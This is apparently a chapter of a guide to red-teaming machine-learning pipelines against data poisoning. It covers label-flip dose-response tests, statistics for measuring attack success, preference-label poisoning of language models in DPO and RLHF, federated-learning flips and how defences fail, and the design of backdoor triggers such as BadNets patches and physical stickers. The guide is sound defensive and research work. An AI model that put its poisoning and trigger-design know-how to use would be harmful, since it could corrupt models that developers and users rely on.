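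A team needs at least three controls to tell what caused a change:

- Clean data. The team trains on the untouched copy with the same settings, which gives the normal accuracy, the normal recall in each class and the clean floor for flips.
- Random flips at the same rate. The team changes the same number of labels, but picks the examples and the wrong labels at random. This separates the effect of the attacker's choices from the effect of having some wrong labels.
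- The trigger shown to a clean model. This gives the clean floor for a backdoor, and it would have exposed the poetry trigger at once.

In the insurer's administrator run, the attacker changes 4,500 labels from "torn" to "wet". The matching random control also changes 4,500 labels, but only about 1,125 of them belong to torn parcels, and about 375 of those become "wet". If this control produced as many torn-to-wet errors as the attack did, the direction of the flips would not explain the damage.

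A backdoor test also needs the poisoned model's results on inputs without the trigger, because a model that has stopped recognising trucks altogether would otherwise appear to have a highly effective backdoor. Souly and colleagues make this comparison for language models by having the model continue the same passages with and without the trigger.

Everything except the planted data should stay the same between runs. Dey and Islam, for instance, used one training recipe throughout, so that differences between models came from the data. If the team tunes the poisoned run's settings until the attack works but leaves the clean run at its defaults, the comparison is unfair.

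Any check that deletes or corrects data also needs a control. Abad and colleagues recommend running each defence with no backdoor present and reporting the clean accuracy afterwards, because a company will mostly use its defences on data that nobody has poisoned. Most of the papers they reviewed didn't discuss this.

### How precise a measured rate is

Suppose the trigger works on 95 of 100 test inputs. The measured rate is 95%, but another 100 inputs might have given 92% or 98%. A *confidence interval* gives a range for the true rate. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals should contain the true rate.

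For a result that is either a success or a failure, the *Wilson interval* is a good default. With n trials, measured rate p and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.95 and n = 100, that gives 88.8% to 97.8%, so the team can't claim from this test that the trigger works more than 90% of the time.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where backdoor test results most often fall. If all 100 attempts succeed, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 96.3% to 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations of language models, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small samples and found that the Wilson interval and a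 Bayesian one called Jeffreys scored best on simulated yes-or-no data.

If a team sees no successes in 300 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from the chance of seeing no successes when the true rate is q, which is (1 − q)³⁰⁰ and equals 5% when q is about 1%. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.3%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the error at each end. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

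Rare classes need extra test inputs for the same reason. A class that makes up 3% of a 1,000-example test set has only 30 examples. If the model gets 27 of them right, recall is 90% with an interval from 74% to 97%, which is too wide to detect anything but a very large drop.

These calculations treat the test inputs as independent. A hundred frames from one video of one truck are closer to one test than to a hundred, so the formula will give far too narrow an interval.

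### Why one training run isn't enough

A confidence interval of this kind accounts for the random choice of test inputs for one trained model, but not for randomness in training. A number called the *seed* controls the model's random starting parameters and the random order of the training examples. With a different seed, the same poisoned data produces a different model, which may have learned the backdoor better or worse, and testing the first model on more inputs wouldn't measure that variation.

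Attack success can vary widely between training runs. After Dey and Islam filtered the dog-to-cat data with one of their label audits, attack success averaged 24.3% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. For a single model at 24.3% on the 1,000 test dogs, the Wilson interval is 21.7% to 27.1%, and the result of another training run could easily fall outside it.

To estimate the average over training runs, the team should treat each run as one observation. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the usual 95% interval for the average extends 2.5s on either side with three runs, 1.2s with five and 0.7s with ten. For the dog-to-cat result, the interval is 24.3% plus or minus 6.2 points. Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval, so the two extra runs are worthwhile when training takes little compute.

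Pooling the inputs from all the runs and counting them as 3,000 trials would be wrong, because all three models saw the same 1,000 dogs. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation between runs. Dey and Islam note that their graphics software can give different results in two runs with the same configuration, and they put the noise at about one point of clean accuracy.

Researchers differ in how many runs they can do. Jha and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. Souly and colleagues trained three language models per setting when training from scratch, and took the median of five runs when only fine-tuning. For a red team, three runs is the minimum and five is a better target.

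Chance also affects which examples are poisoned. If every run flips the labels of the same 500 photographs, the result describes only those 500. In the insurer's annotator test, each run should use a different annotator's share, because one annotator may have received many borderline photographs and another almost none.

### Fixing the thresholds before the test

Whoever decides how much damage counts as a failure should do so before seeing any results from the poisoned runs. Afterwards, it is too easy to choose a limit that the model happens to meet, or to pick whichever of ten class recalls looks most alarming.

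The limit should come from the harm the business can accept. Suppose the insurer decides that poisoned labels must not raise the share of torn parcels that the model calls wet by more than 5 points. (In the test the two classes are interchangeable, which keeps it harmless, but they stand in for a pair where the error would matter.) The team might write down these rules:

| Item | Rule fixed in advance |
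|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of torn test photographs that the model calls wet, minus the clean floor |
| Limit | 5 points |
| Test inputs | 1,000 torn photographs, labelled by the insurer's own staff |
| Runs | Five on clean data and five for each attacker, all with different seeds |
| Pass | The whole 95% interval for the rise is below 5 points |
| Fail | The whole interval is above 5 points |
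| Inconclusive | The interval includes 5 points. The team adds five runs to each group once, then reports the result whatever it is. |
| Also reported | Clean accuracy, recall in all four classes and the confusion matrix |

The clean runs show whether five runs per group are enough. If the torn-to-wet rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs in both the clean and the poisoned group, the interval for the difference extends about 2.2 points either way. A measured rise of 2 points passes, since the interval ends at 4.2. A rise of 8 points fails, and a rise of 5 is inconclusive. If the clean runs vary much more than that, the team should plan more runs before it trains any poisoned model.

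This interval treats the 1,000 photographs as fixed. To include the uncertainty from the choice of photographs, the team can use a *bootstrap*. They redraw both the runs and the photographs at random many times, with repeats allowed, and record how much the result varies.

A single main measure matters because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team checks ten class recalls, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40% when the checks are independent. The red team can avoid this by naming the attacked class in advance. Those monitoring the real pipeline don't know which class an attacker would choose, so they need a stricter limit for each class and will miss smaller attacks as a result.

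Backdoor tests need a rule for what counts as a success on each input, as well as a limit on the success rate. For a classifier, success means that the model outputs the attacker's label. If the attack is meant to make a language model produce gibberish, the tester has to judge what counts as gibberish. Souly and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and count an attack as successful if perplexity rises by more than 50 on average after the trigger. Their poisoned models finished above 200, so a slightly different cutoff would not have changed the result. A red team whose model ends up at 55 has no such margin, and its result is credible only if it wrote down the cutoff beforehand.

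## Testing a pipeline with flipped labels

The insurer has set a limit of 5 points on the rise in the share of torn parcels that its model classifies as wet. To find out how many wrong labels would push the model past that limit, the red team trains the same model on copies of the data, each with more flipped labels than the last.

### How flips move a decision boundary

Take two classes, s and t, such as torn and wet parcels. Some photographs are ambiguous, so let p be the true probability that a parcel with a given appearance belongs to s. The classifier with the fewest errors predicts s whenever p is above 1/2, and its decision boundary is where p equals 1/2.

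Now suppose someone flips each label with probability η, whichever class it belongs to. An input can carry the label s because it belongs to s and kept its label, or because it belongs to t and has a flipped one. The probability of the label s becomes

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

This equals 1/2 when p = 1/2, for any η below 1/2. Symmetric random flips therefore leave the ideal boundary where it was, even if 40% of the labels are wrong. They do make the labels less informative. If 90% of similar inputs had the label s before the flips, only 74% have it at η = 0.2. At η = 0.5, the labels contain no information about the class.

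Flips from s to t alone have a different effect. The probability of the label s falls to (1 − η)p, and the boundary moves to the inputs where

p = 1/(2(1 − η))

At η = 0.2 the boundary is p = 0.625, so the model now classifies inputs with p between 0.5 and 0.625 as t instead of s. At η = 0.5 the boundary reaches p = 1, and the model stops predicting s.

If there are K classes and random flips spread evenly over the wrong labels, the most probable class stays in front until η reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. If instead a share η of trucks is relabeled "deer", "truck" stays ahead of "deer" only where (1 − 2η) times the probability of a truck exceeds the probability of a deer. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with 30% of the trucks flipped, an image has to be more than 2.5 times as likely to be a truck as a deer, which most photographs of trucks easily are.

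The η in these formulas is the flip rate among similar inputs, which may be very different from the poisoning rate. One dishonest annotator at the insurer's contractor can flip only 3.3% of all torn parcels. But if the contractor assigns work by depot, that annotator might label every torn parcel from one depot. The flip rate there would be 100%, and the model could fail on that depot's parcels if they look different from the rest.

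### Why real models depart from the ideal

The formulas assume unlimited data. A real training set may contain only a few examples that resemble a given input, and most of them can be flipped by chance. At η = 0.2, this happens about 6% of the time with five similar examples and about 0.04% of the time with 25. Symmetric flips also shrink the difference between the classes by a factor of 1 − 2η, so estimating that difference equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data. That is 2.8 times as much at η = 0.2 and 25 times as much at η = 0.4.

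The effect of flipped labels also depends on the type of model. A linear classifier separates classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A mislabelled example far from the line produces a large loss, and reducing that loss can tilt the whole line and change predictions for inputs nowhere near the example.

A large neural network has enough parameters to fit almost every training label, including the wrong ones, so it can memorise a flipped example and then misclassify new inputs that closely resemble it. Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so the damage depends partly on when training stops. The red team should therefore train for as long as the company normally does, even if a longer run would cause more damage.

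### Which labels to flip

Random flips, which also serve as a control, are the easiest to plant. They imitate careless annotation more than a deliberate attack.

Class-to-class flips, such as changing "torn" labels to "wet", simulate an attacker who wants the model to make a particular mistake. They damage the targeted class more than the same number of random flips because they all push one decision boundary in the same direction.

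Subpopulation flips affect only some members of a class, such as torn parcels from one depot. The team has to define the group before the test and measure recall on that group separately.

In influence-selected flipping, the attacker flips the labels of the examples they expect to change the model most. This requires access to much of the training set and some way to estimate each example's effect, so it suits the administrator at the contractor better than the annotator. It also takes the most work to set up, so a team has little reason to try it if class-to-class flips have already made the model fail the company's limit.

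### Running the test

After the clean runs, which need several seeds, the team chooses a series of flip rates, preferably expressed as shares of the attacked class. The series should include the rates each imitated attacker could really achieve, plus a few higher ones so the team can see where the model breaks. Within one seed, each higher rate should keep the flips from the rate below and add more, so that any difference in results comes from the added flips and not from a new selection of photographs. Different seeds should use different selections.

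The team then retrains the model at each flip rate, using the company's normal training process. If the company updates last quarter's model instead of training from scratch, the test has to do the same, because what the model learned from older, correct labels can weaken the effect of the flips. Plotting the rise in errors against the flip rate gives a *dose-response curve*.

Invented results for the insurer illustrate this. Of its 1,000 torn test photographs, 30 have p below 0.5, so even an ideal classifier calls them wet. Another 80 have p between 0.5 and 0.833, and the other 890 have a higher p. As the boundary moves up from 0.5, the classifier calls more of the 80 wet. The measured rises are averages over five runs, and the intervals assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, as in the insurer's plan.

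| Torn labels changed to "wet" | Share of class | Ideal boundary | Ideal rise (points) | Measured rise (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.3% | 0.517 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.9 to 2.5 | Pass |
| 1,500 | 10% | 0.556 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 3.6 | Pass |
| 3,000 | 20% | 0.625 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 to 6.1 | Inconclusive |
| 4,500 | 30% | 0.714 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 6.0 to 10.4 | Fail |
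| 6,000 | 40% | 0.833 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 14.8 to 19.2 | Fail |

In this example, one annotator can't do unacceptable damage, but the administrator can. The 20% rung needs the five extra runs per group that the plan allows. If the average stayed at 3.9, the interval would narrow to about 2.5 to 5.3, which is still inconclusive. The insurer should therefore aim for label checks that reliably detect more than 1,500 flips, the highest rung that clearly passed.

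The curve gets steeper as it rises. A team that tested only 10% and drew a straight line from zero through that result would expect a rise of 4.2 points at 30% and wrongly conclude that the insurer was safe from the administrator.

### Linear models and random forests

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured a curve of this kind for random flips. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), two collections of small greyscale images with ten classes each. For each collection, they trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000 with correct labels.

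Two of their models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, were linear. The third was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (100 here), each trained on a different random sample of the data.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Fall at 5% flips | Fall at 10% | Fall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 points | 4.2 | 7.1 |
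| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An ideal classifier would lose no accuracy here, since 20% is far below the 90% at which random flips change the answer in a ten-class problem. The random forest comes close because if one tree memorises a wrong label, the trees that didn't train on that example can outvote it. The linear models have no such protection. They also have 784 pixel weights and a constant for each of ten classes, or 7,850 parameters for 8,000 examples, so they can easily fit wrong labels.

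Some of the falls get smaller as the rate rises, which is a sign of noise. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed seed throughout, and the largest fall for the random forest amounts to 15 test images. The gap between the forest and the linear models is too large and consistent to dismiss as noise, but the order of the forest's three results is not meaningful.

They also have too little evidence to infer that the damage was spread over many classes. They rely on an average of per-class scores that fell along with accuracy, but in a test set with ten classes of similar size, the collapse of one class would lower both figures by similar amounts. Only recall for each class can show how widely the damage spread. The forest's resistance to random flips is also no evidence that it would resist flips from one class to another, because those move even the ideal boundary.

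### The 48 flipped trucks

Dahme reports a much more alarming result for his traffic-sound classifier, which sorts about 9,600 recordings into six classes. Changing 48 truck labels to "car", which he describes as a poisoning rate of 0.5%, reportedly made it misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars.

The 0.5% rate understates the attack's size, because the 48 flips changed 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The 0.5% is also a share of all the recordings. If about 70% of them were used for training, as with the trucks, the rate in the training set was closer to 0.7%. At η = 0.26, the ideal boundary between two classes moves from 0.5 to about 0.68. That shift could cause nearly every truck to be misclassified only if nearly all of them were already hard to tell from cars.

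So the result depends on how often the clean model made the same mistake. Dahme puts this rate at about 0%, but he reports overall accuracy of 87.6% before and after the attack. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean model had recognised 90% of them and the poisoned model at most 4%, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.3 points.

The simplest explanation is that the clean model already called most trucks cars, in which case the flips changed very little. Cars make up 84.4% of the data, so a program that always answered "car" would score only 3.2 points below the clean model. An improvement in the poisoned model's recognition of cars could also have hidden the fall, as could a clean model that mistook most trucks for buses.

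The results at the other flip rates make the claim look weaker. The reported success rate was 94.9% with 96 flips, which is more than half of the training trucks, and 95.7% with 192 flips, which is more than the number of trucks in the training set. The success rate was therefore the same at a 26% flip rate as when no correct truck label could remain, so it doesn't appear to depend on how many labels were flipped.

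The test set was also small. Dahme's single-run figure of 94.87% matches 37 out of 39, which suggests that he had 39 test trucks. He acknowledges that the small number of training trucks partly explains the result. The experiment needs a confusion matrix for the clean model and runs with perhaps five, ten and 20 flips. Without these, it isn't good evidence that 48 wrong labels can disable a working classifier.

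### Mistakes in the test itself

*Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for the open-source security library SecML-Torch, contains a mistake. Its exercise swaps the labels on half of the zeros and half of the ones in a set of 10,000 MNIST digits. The poisoned model correctly classifies only 3.5% of test zeros, compared with 87.1% for the "normal" model. Yet its overall accuracy is higher, at 81.6% against 72.4%.

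The tutorial's "normal" model was also poisoned, so comparing it with the flipped-label model doesn't show that flipping labels improved the model. The code for the normal run reuses the training data from the earlier backdoor exercise, in which a fifth of the images have a patch and a false label. A team can catch this kind of error by checking the hash of the clean training file before each baseline run.

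The collapse in accuracy on the zeros is also less informative than it looks. With half of each class swapped, η is 0.5, and the labels contain no information that distinguishes zeros from ones. In the one run reported, the model classified 89% of the zeros as ones and only 8% of the ones as zeros, but another seed might have produced the reverse. Averaging the results for zeros over several runs could hide this instability, so the team should report each run separately at rates near 0.5.

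Wrong labels in the test set can make the damage appear in the wrong class. Suppose the test set has 1,000 torn and 1,000 wet parcels, and an attacker has labelled 300 of the torn ones "wet". A perfect model now scores 1,000 out of 1,300 on parcels labelled "wet", or 77%, so it seems to have trouble with wet parcels.

The training labels probably contain ordinary mistakes before the red team touches them. If a share ε is already wrong at random in a two-class problem, and the team flips a random share η, the total share of wrong labels is

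ε + η − 2εη

The last term accounts for planted flips that correct labels that were already wrong. With 5% existing errors, 10% planted flips give 14% wrong labels, not 15%. The clean baseline already includes the damage from existing errors, so the curve measures only what the planted flips add. Staff can estimate ε by relabelling a random sample of a few hundred examples before the test.

### Flipped preferences in language models

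A red team can run the same kind of test on the preference marks that developers use to tune language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) is a common method that trains on marked pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, its loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability the model assigned before tuning, β sets how strongly tuning ties π to π₀, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Lowering the loss makes a more likely relative to b. A flip swaps a and b, so training makes b more likely relative to a.

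The two-class formula applies here too. If 90% of people prefer a, flipping 20% of the labels at random leaves a marked as preferred in 74% of them. An ideal model still favours a, but its log-odds for a fall from 2.2 to about 1.0. Random flips therefore tend to weaken the preference a model learns in tuning before they reverse it.

*CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels in a set of safety preferences and scored the resulting models on a clean test set. Every method deteriorated, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. Versions of DPO that correct for a general level of noise deteriorated more slowly, but still did noticeably worse at the higher flip rates.

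Real annotators don't make mistakes at random, since some pairs are harder to judge than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) imitated this with a small program that gives each pair a flip probability based on its features, then flips the pairs above a threshold. A team that tests a defence only on random flips may overestimate how much it helps. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the proposed method beat ordinary DPO by 0.25 in relative error when the flips were random, but by only 0.14 when they depended on the pair's features.

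An attacker can also flip preferences on a single subject. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds the preference pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The reward model then scores answers on that topic wrongly, and the language model trained on those scores departs from its owner's intent. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises another attack, RankPoison, in which a hostile annotator flips labels so that the tuned model writes longer answers, while its behaviour on other prompts barely suffers. To look for either effect, a team needs test prompts on the attacked topic or a measure of the attacked trait.

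*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a minimum number of label flips needed to produce a chosen change in a simplified model, which scores answers with a weighted sum of fixed features. Each flip shifts that model's training gradient by an amount that stays the same throughout training and is larger when the two answers differ more. If G is the length of the clean-data gradient at the model the attacker wants, reaching that model exactly takes at least G/(2β) flips.

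A defender can use this bound to rule attacks out. If the bound is 5,000 flips, an annotator with 2,000 pairs can't produce that model exactly. An annotator with more pairs than the bound may not be able to either. In a small test, the researchers chose a target they knew they could reach by flipping seven of 50 pairs, and their method found all seven flips. This confirms that the calculation works, but not that seven flips can redirect a commercial chatbot.

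The same group, Yang, Xu and Lai, tested a defence at larger scale in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They flipped the labels on 48,000 of 160,000 preference pairs and measured how far the model diverged from one trained on clean labels. When they flipped the pairs with the largest possible effect, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO. It fell to 0.018 when they first discarded the 48,000 pairs with the largest possible effect.

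That comparison overstates the defence's benefit, because the discarded pairs were exactly the ones the attacker had flipped. The gain was much smaller against flips chosen to steer the model towards a particular target. Keeping the model close to its starting point gave a divergence of 0.130, and discarding pairs as well lowered it to 0.118. The defender also has to guess the number of flips. Too high a guess removes good data, which can outweigh the benefit at low flip rates. These experiments again used the simplified model, so they give little evidence of the effect's size in a full language model.

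Existing noise is a bigger problem for preference labels than for parcel labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) compared the labels on 8,000 untouched pairs with the choices of an independent reward model and found that they disagreed on 22.9%. If every disagreement were a wrong label, adding 20% random flips would make about 34% of the labels wrong. The true figure is probably lower, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some pairs have no clearly better answer. Even so, the baseline is far from clean, and the team should have people recheck part of it.

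*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* offers a useful design for the final measurement. A judge compares each poisoned model's answers with those of a clean model trained on the unflipped labels, and the win rate is averaged over three seeds of the clean model. A win rate of 50% means that the flips did no measurable harm.

### Clients that flip labels in federated learning

In federated learning, each client trains on its own data, and a server combines the clients' updates into a new shared model every round. The server never sees the labels, so it can't check them for flips. Its defences have to use the updates or other information from the clients.

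In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) made 40% of the clients malicious and had them swap labels in fixed pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on). The experiments used 100 clients for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10. In the "mixed" setting each client had a random sample of the data, and in the "skewed" setting clients had different proportions of each class. The figures are accuracy averaged over all training rounds.

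| How the server combines updates | MNIST, mixed | MNIST, skewed | CIFAR-10, mixed | CIFAR-10, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51.9% | 54.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Median: the middle value of each parameter | 96.1% | 95.7% | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| Multi-Krum: keeps updates close to the others | 97.5% | 96.7% | 32.9% | 44.1% |
| FLAME: clusters updates and adds noise | 97.4% | 97.0% | 67.3% | 37.8% |
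| FoolsGold: distrusts updates that are too similar | 0.4% | 3.6% | 70.1% | 56.0% |
| AntiFLipper: distrusts clients with low accuracy | 97.1% | 96.8% | 70.1% | 68.2% |

If the server could pool the data, η would be 0.4 within each pair and the ideal boundary wouldn't move. But the plain average scored close to 50% on MNIST, about what a model would score by identifying the pair and guessing between its two digits. Averaging separately trained models isn't equivalent to training on the pooled labels, and a 60 to 40 majority leaves little margin for error.

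The model trained with FoolsGold scored 0.4% accuracy. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the model must have learned the swapped labels almost perfectly. FoolsGold had apparently removed the honest clients' influence and kept the attackers'. Rahman and colleagues attribute its failure on skewed data to differences among honest clients, but it did even worse when the clients had similar data.

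Multi-Krum and FLAME also scored below the plain average in some of the CIFAR-10 tests, so a company can't assume that a defence with good published results will help on its own data. Because the comparison has no run without malicious clients, it doesn't show how much damage remained after the better defences.

In AntiFLipper, each client measures the shared model's accuracy on its own labels and reports the result to the server. A client with flipped labels should report low accuracy, and the server excludes clients whose trust score stays too low for six rounds. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, this method flagged every malicious client and no honest ones, but they acknowledge that a client able to fake its accuracy can avoid the penalty. The server could also exclude an honest client with unusual data. The tests covered only one proportion of malicious clients, with every label flipped,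 so a red team should add clients that flip only some of their labels and honest clients with very unusual data.

A high overall score can hide poor performance on the attacked class. In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) made 5% to 25% of 50 clients flip the labels of one class to another. They measured recall for the attacked class as well as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On network-intrusion records with 25% malicious clients, a model trained with Krum, a defence that keeps only the most typical update, had an F1 score of 0.975 but recognised only 54% of the attacked class. With GShield, the paper's own defence, the model scored 0.981 and recognised 84%.

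Some of their curves are hard to interpret, though. On another network dataset, a model trained with the median defence correctly classified 35% of the attacked class when 5% of clients were malicious and 80% when 10% were. Doubling the number of attackers shouldn't help the model, so the difference probably reflects which clients were malicious or ordinary variation between runs. The test needs repeated runs with different malicious clients at each rate.

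GShield learns what normal updates look like during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, and in its evaluation malicious clients joined only after those rounds. A real attacker might join at the start, and its updates would then become part of what the server treats as normal. A red team testing this kind of defence should run it once with malicious clients joining late and once with them present from the first round.

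## Testing a classifier with a planted trigger

If the insurer's contractor also photographs the parcels, its staff control both the photograph and the label in each training example and can plant a backdoor. A red team imitates this by putting a harmless trigger on some photographs, changing their labels and retraining the model. A badly chosen trigger can give a high attack success rate when there is no backdoor, or fail in a pipeline that is vulnerable.

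### How stamped images install a backdoor

The team picks some training images, stamps the trigger T on them and relabels them with the target class t. Call the untouched examples C and the stamped ones P. The training loss now has two parts:

Σ L(F(x; θ), y), summed over C, + Σ L(F(T(x); θ), t), summed over P

The clean part of the loss is small when the model classifies clean images correctly, and the poisoned part is small when it outputs t for stamped images. Training reduces the sum of the two parts without distinguishing between them.

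In version B of the truck-and-deer attack, P has 1,500 images and C has 48,500. Suppose a model has learned the normal task, with an average loss of 0.1 on C, but gives "deer" a probability of 0.1% on each patched truck. Each patched truck then has a loss of 6.9. Together, the patched trucks add about 10,400 to the total loss, while the clean images add 4,850, so learning the patch is the quickest way to lower the loss.

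Suppose the network contains a patch detector a(x), which equals 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise, and a weight w that adds w·a(x) to the score for "deer". With the usual loss, the slope of the total with respect to w is

−Σ (1 − p(x)), summed over P

where p(x) is the probability of "deer" on the stamped image. Clean images drop out because a(x) is 0 for them. Every remaining term has the same sign, so every patched truck pushes w upwards until p(x) is close to 1. Going from 0.1% to 99% takes a w of about 11.5.

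Ordinary features are harder to learn. Brown fur is evidence for a deer but also for a horse or a dog, so different training images push its weight in different directions. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) likewise describes how gradients from a constant trigger add up across a batch, while those from varied clean features partly cancel. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, adds that poisoned examples all share one target class, which concentrates their updates further.

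The same slope explains why clean accuracy barely moves, since changing w has no effect on an image without the patch. A real network also has to build the detector, using parameters that other features need, so some interference is possible. a(x) also has to be close to 0 on clean images. If 500 clean truck images had a white mark in the same corner, their correct labels would push w back down.

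### How quickly and how cheaply models learn a trigger

Measurements mostly fit this account. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the training loss fell faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, and faster still at higher poisoning rates. *DLP* (2024) found higher accuracy on poisoned examples early in training on CIFAR-10. But in *BackdoorBench*, the loss for the simple patch attack sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and the backdoor still ended up strong. A red team should therefore finish a training run even if the trigger seems to have failed early on.

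*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) names three things that determine success: the share of poisoned examples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, work out how they trade off in a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that separates two bell-shaped clouds of data. Let π be the share of the source class that the attacker poisons and α the strength of the trigger. To reach a given success rate when π is small, the attacker needs

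α ∝ π^(−1/2) if the model is linear

α ∝ π^(−1/4) if the neuron can form a detector for the trigger

So an attacker who poisons one hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the other model. On data simulated to resemble handwritten threes and eights, with 1% of the source class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the detector and 15% without it. A team that tests the attack on a linear model because it trains quickly may badly underestimate its own exposure.

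Seddik and Seddik also prove that overall clean accuracy in this model changes only in proportion to π². The larger effects, in proportion to π, cancel out because the poison helps one class about as much as it hurts the other. Measuring recall for each class could therefore reveal a small shift that is not visible in overall accuracy.

They suggest that their result helps explain why Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents for language models of different sizes. That link is weak because, with a fixed trigger, their own formula requires a constant *share* of poisoned examples, so the number would still grow with the dataset.

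### BadNets, the first patch attack

Gu and colleagues observed that a backdoor would be easy to build with two networks, one for the normal task and one to detect the trigger. Their attacker couldn't change the network's design, so they asked whether one ordinary network could learn both tasks from poisoned data.

Besides the single-pixel attacks on one digit at a time, they trained a network to classify each digit as the next one up whenever the trigger appeared. It did so on more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The attack worked with 10% of the training images poisoned, a large share compared with later attacks.

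Two details of the design are worth copying. Gu and colleagues kept the original images alongside the stamped copies, so the network was trained on the same digit with and without the trigger, under different labels. They also confirmed that the corner they used was always dark in clean images, so a bright pixel there always meant that the image had been stamped.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of American road signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker relabelled stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

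| | Untampered | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | Not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored networks would pass validation. They probably would if validation measured only overall accuracy, but the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, which testing each class separately should reveal. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of that loss the poison caused.

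The sticker also worked outside the dataset. The team put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often.

They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. An untampered network lost 2.5 points when the trigger appeared. The paper's headline figure of a 25-point drop comes from a version in which the attacker had also amplified the trigger-detecting neurons by hand.

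### Choosing a type of trigger

The right trigger depends on the attacker the team is imitating. Vassilev and colleagues describe the main families.

| Trigger | What the attacker has to do | What the test reveals about the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Edit images and labels, then add the same patch to an input at use | Whether anyone compares images with their labels, and whether preprocessing removes small marks |
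| Blended pattern | The same, with a faint change across the whole image | Whether reviewers notice faint changes, and whether resizing or compression removes them |
| Physical object | Get photographs of the object into the training set, then bring the object to the camera | Whether the trigger works across angles, distances and lighting |
| Input-dependent change | Run a program that computes a different change for each image, in training and at use | Whether the checks depend on finding one repeated pattern |
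| Clean-label | Alter images but leave every label correct | Whether the company relies on label review alone |

An attacker using a physical trigger doesn't need access to the digital input when the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Innocent people also wear sunglasses, which is a drawback for the attacker and makes near-trigger accuracy more important than it is with an artificial patch. Other attacks vary a patch's position so that the model learns to recognise it anywhere in the image.

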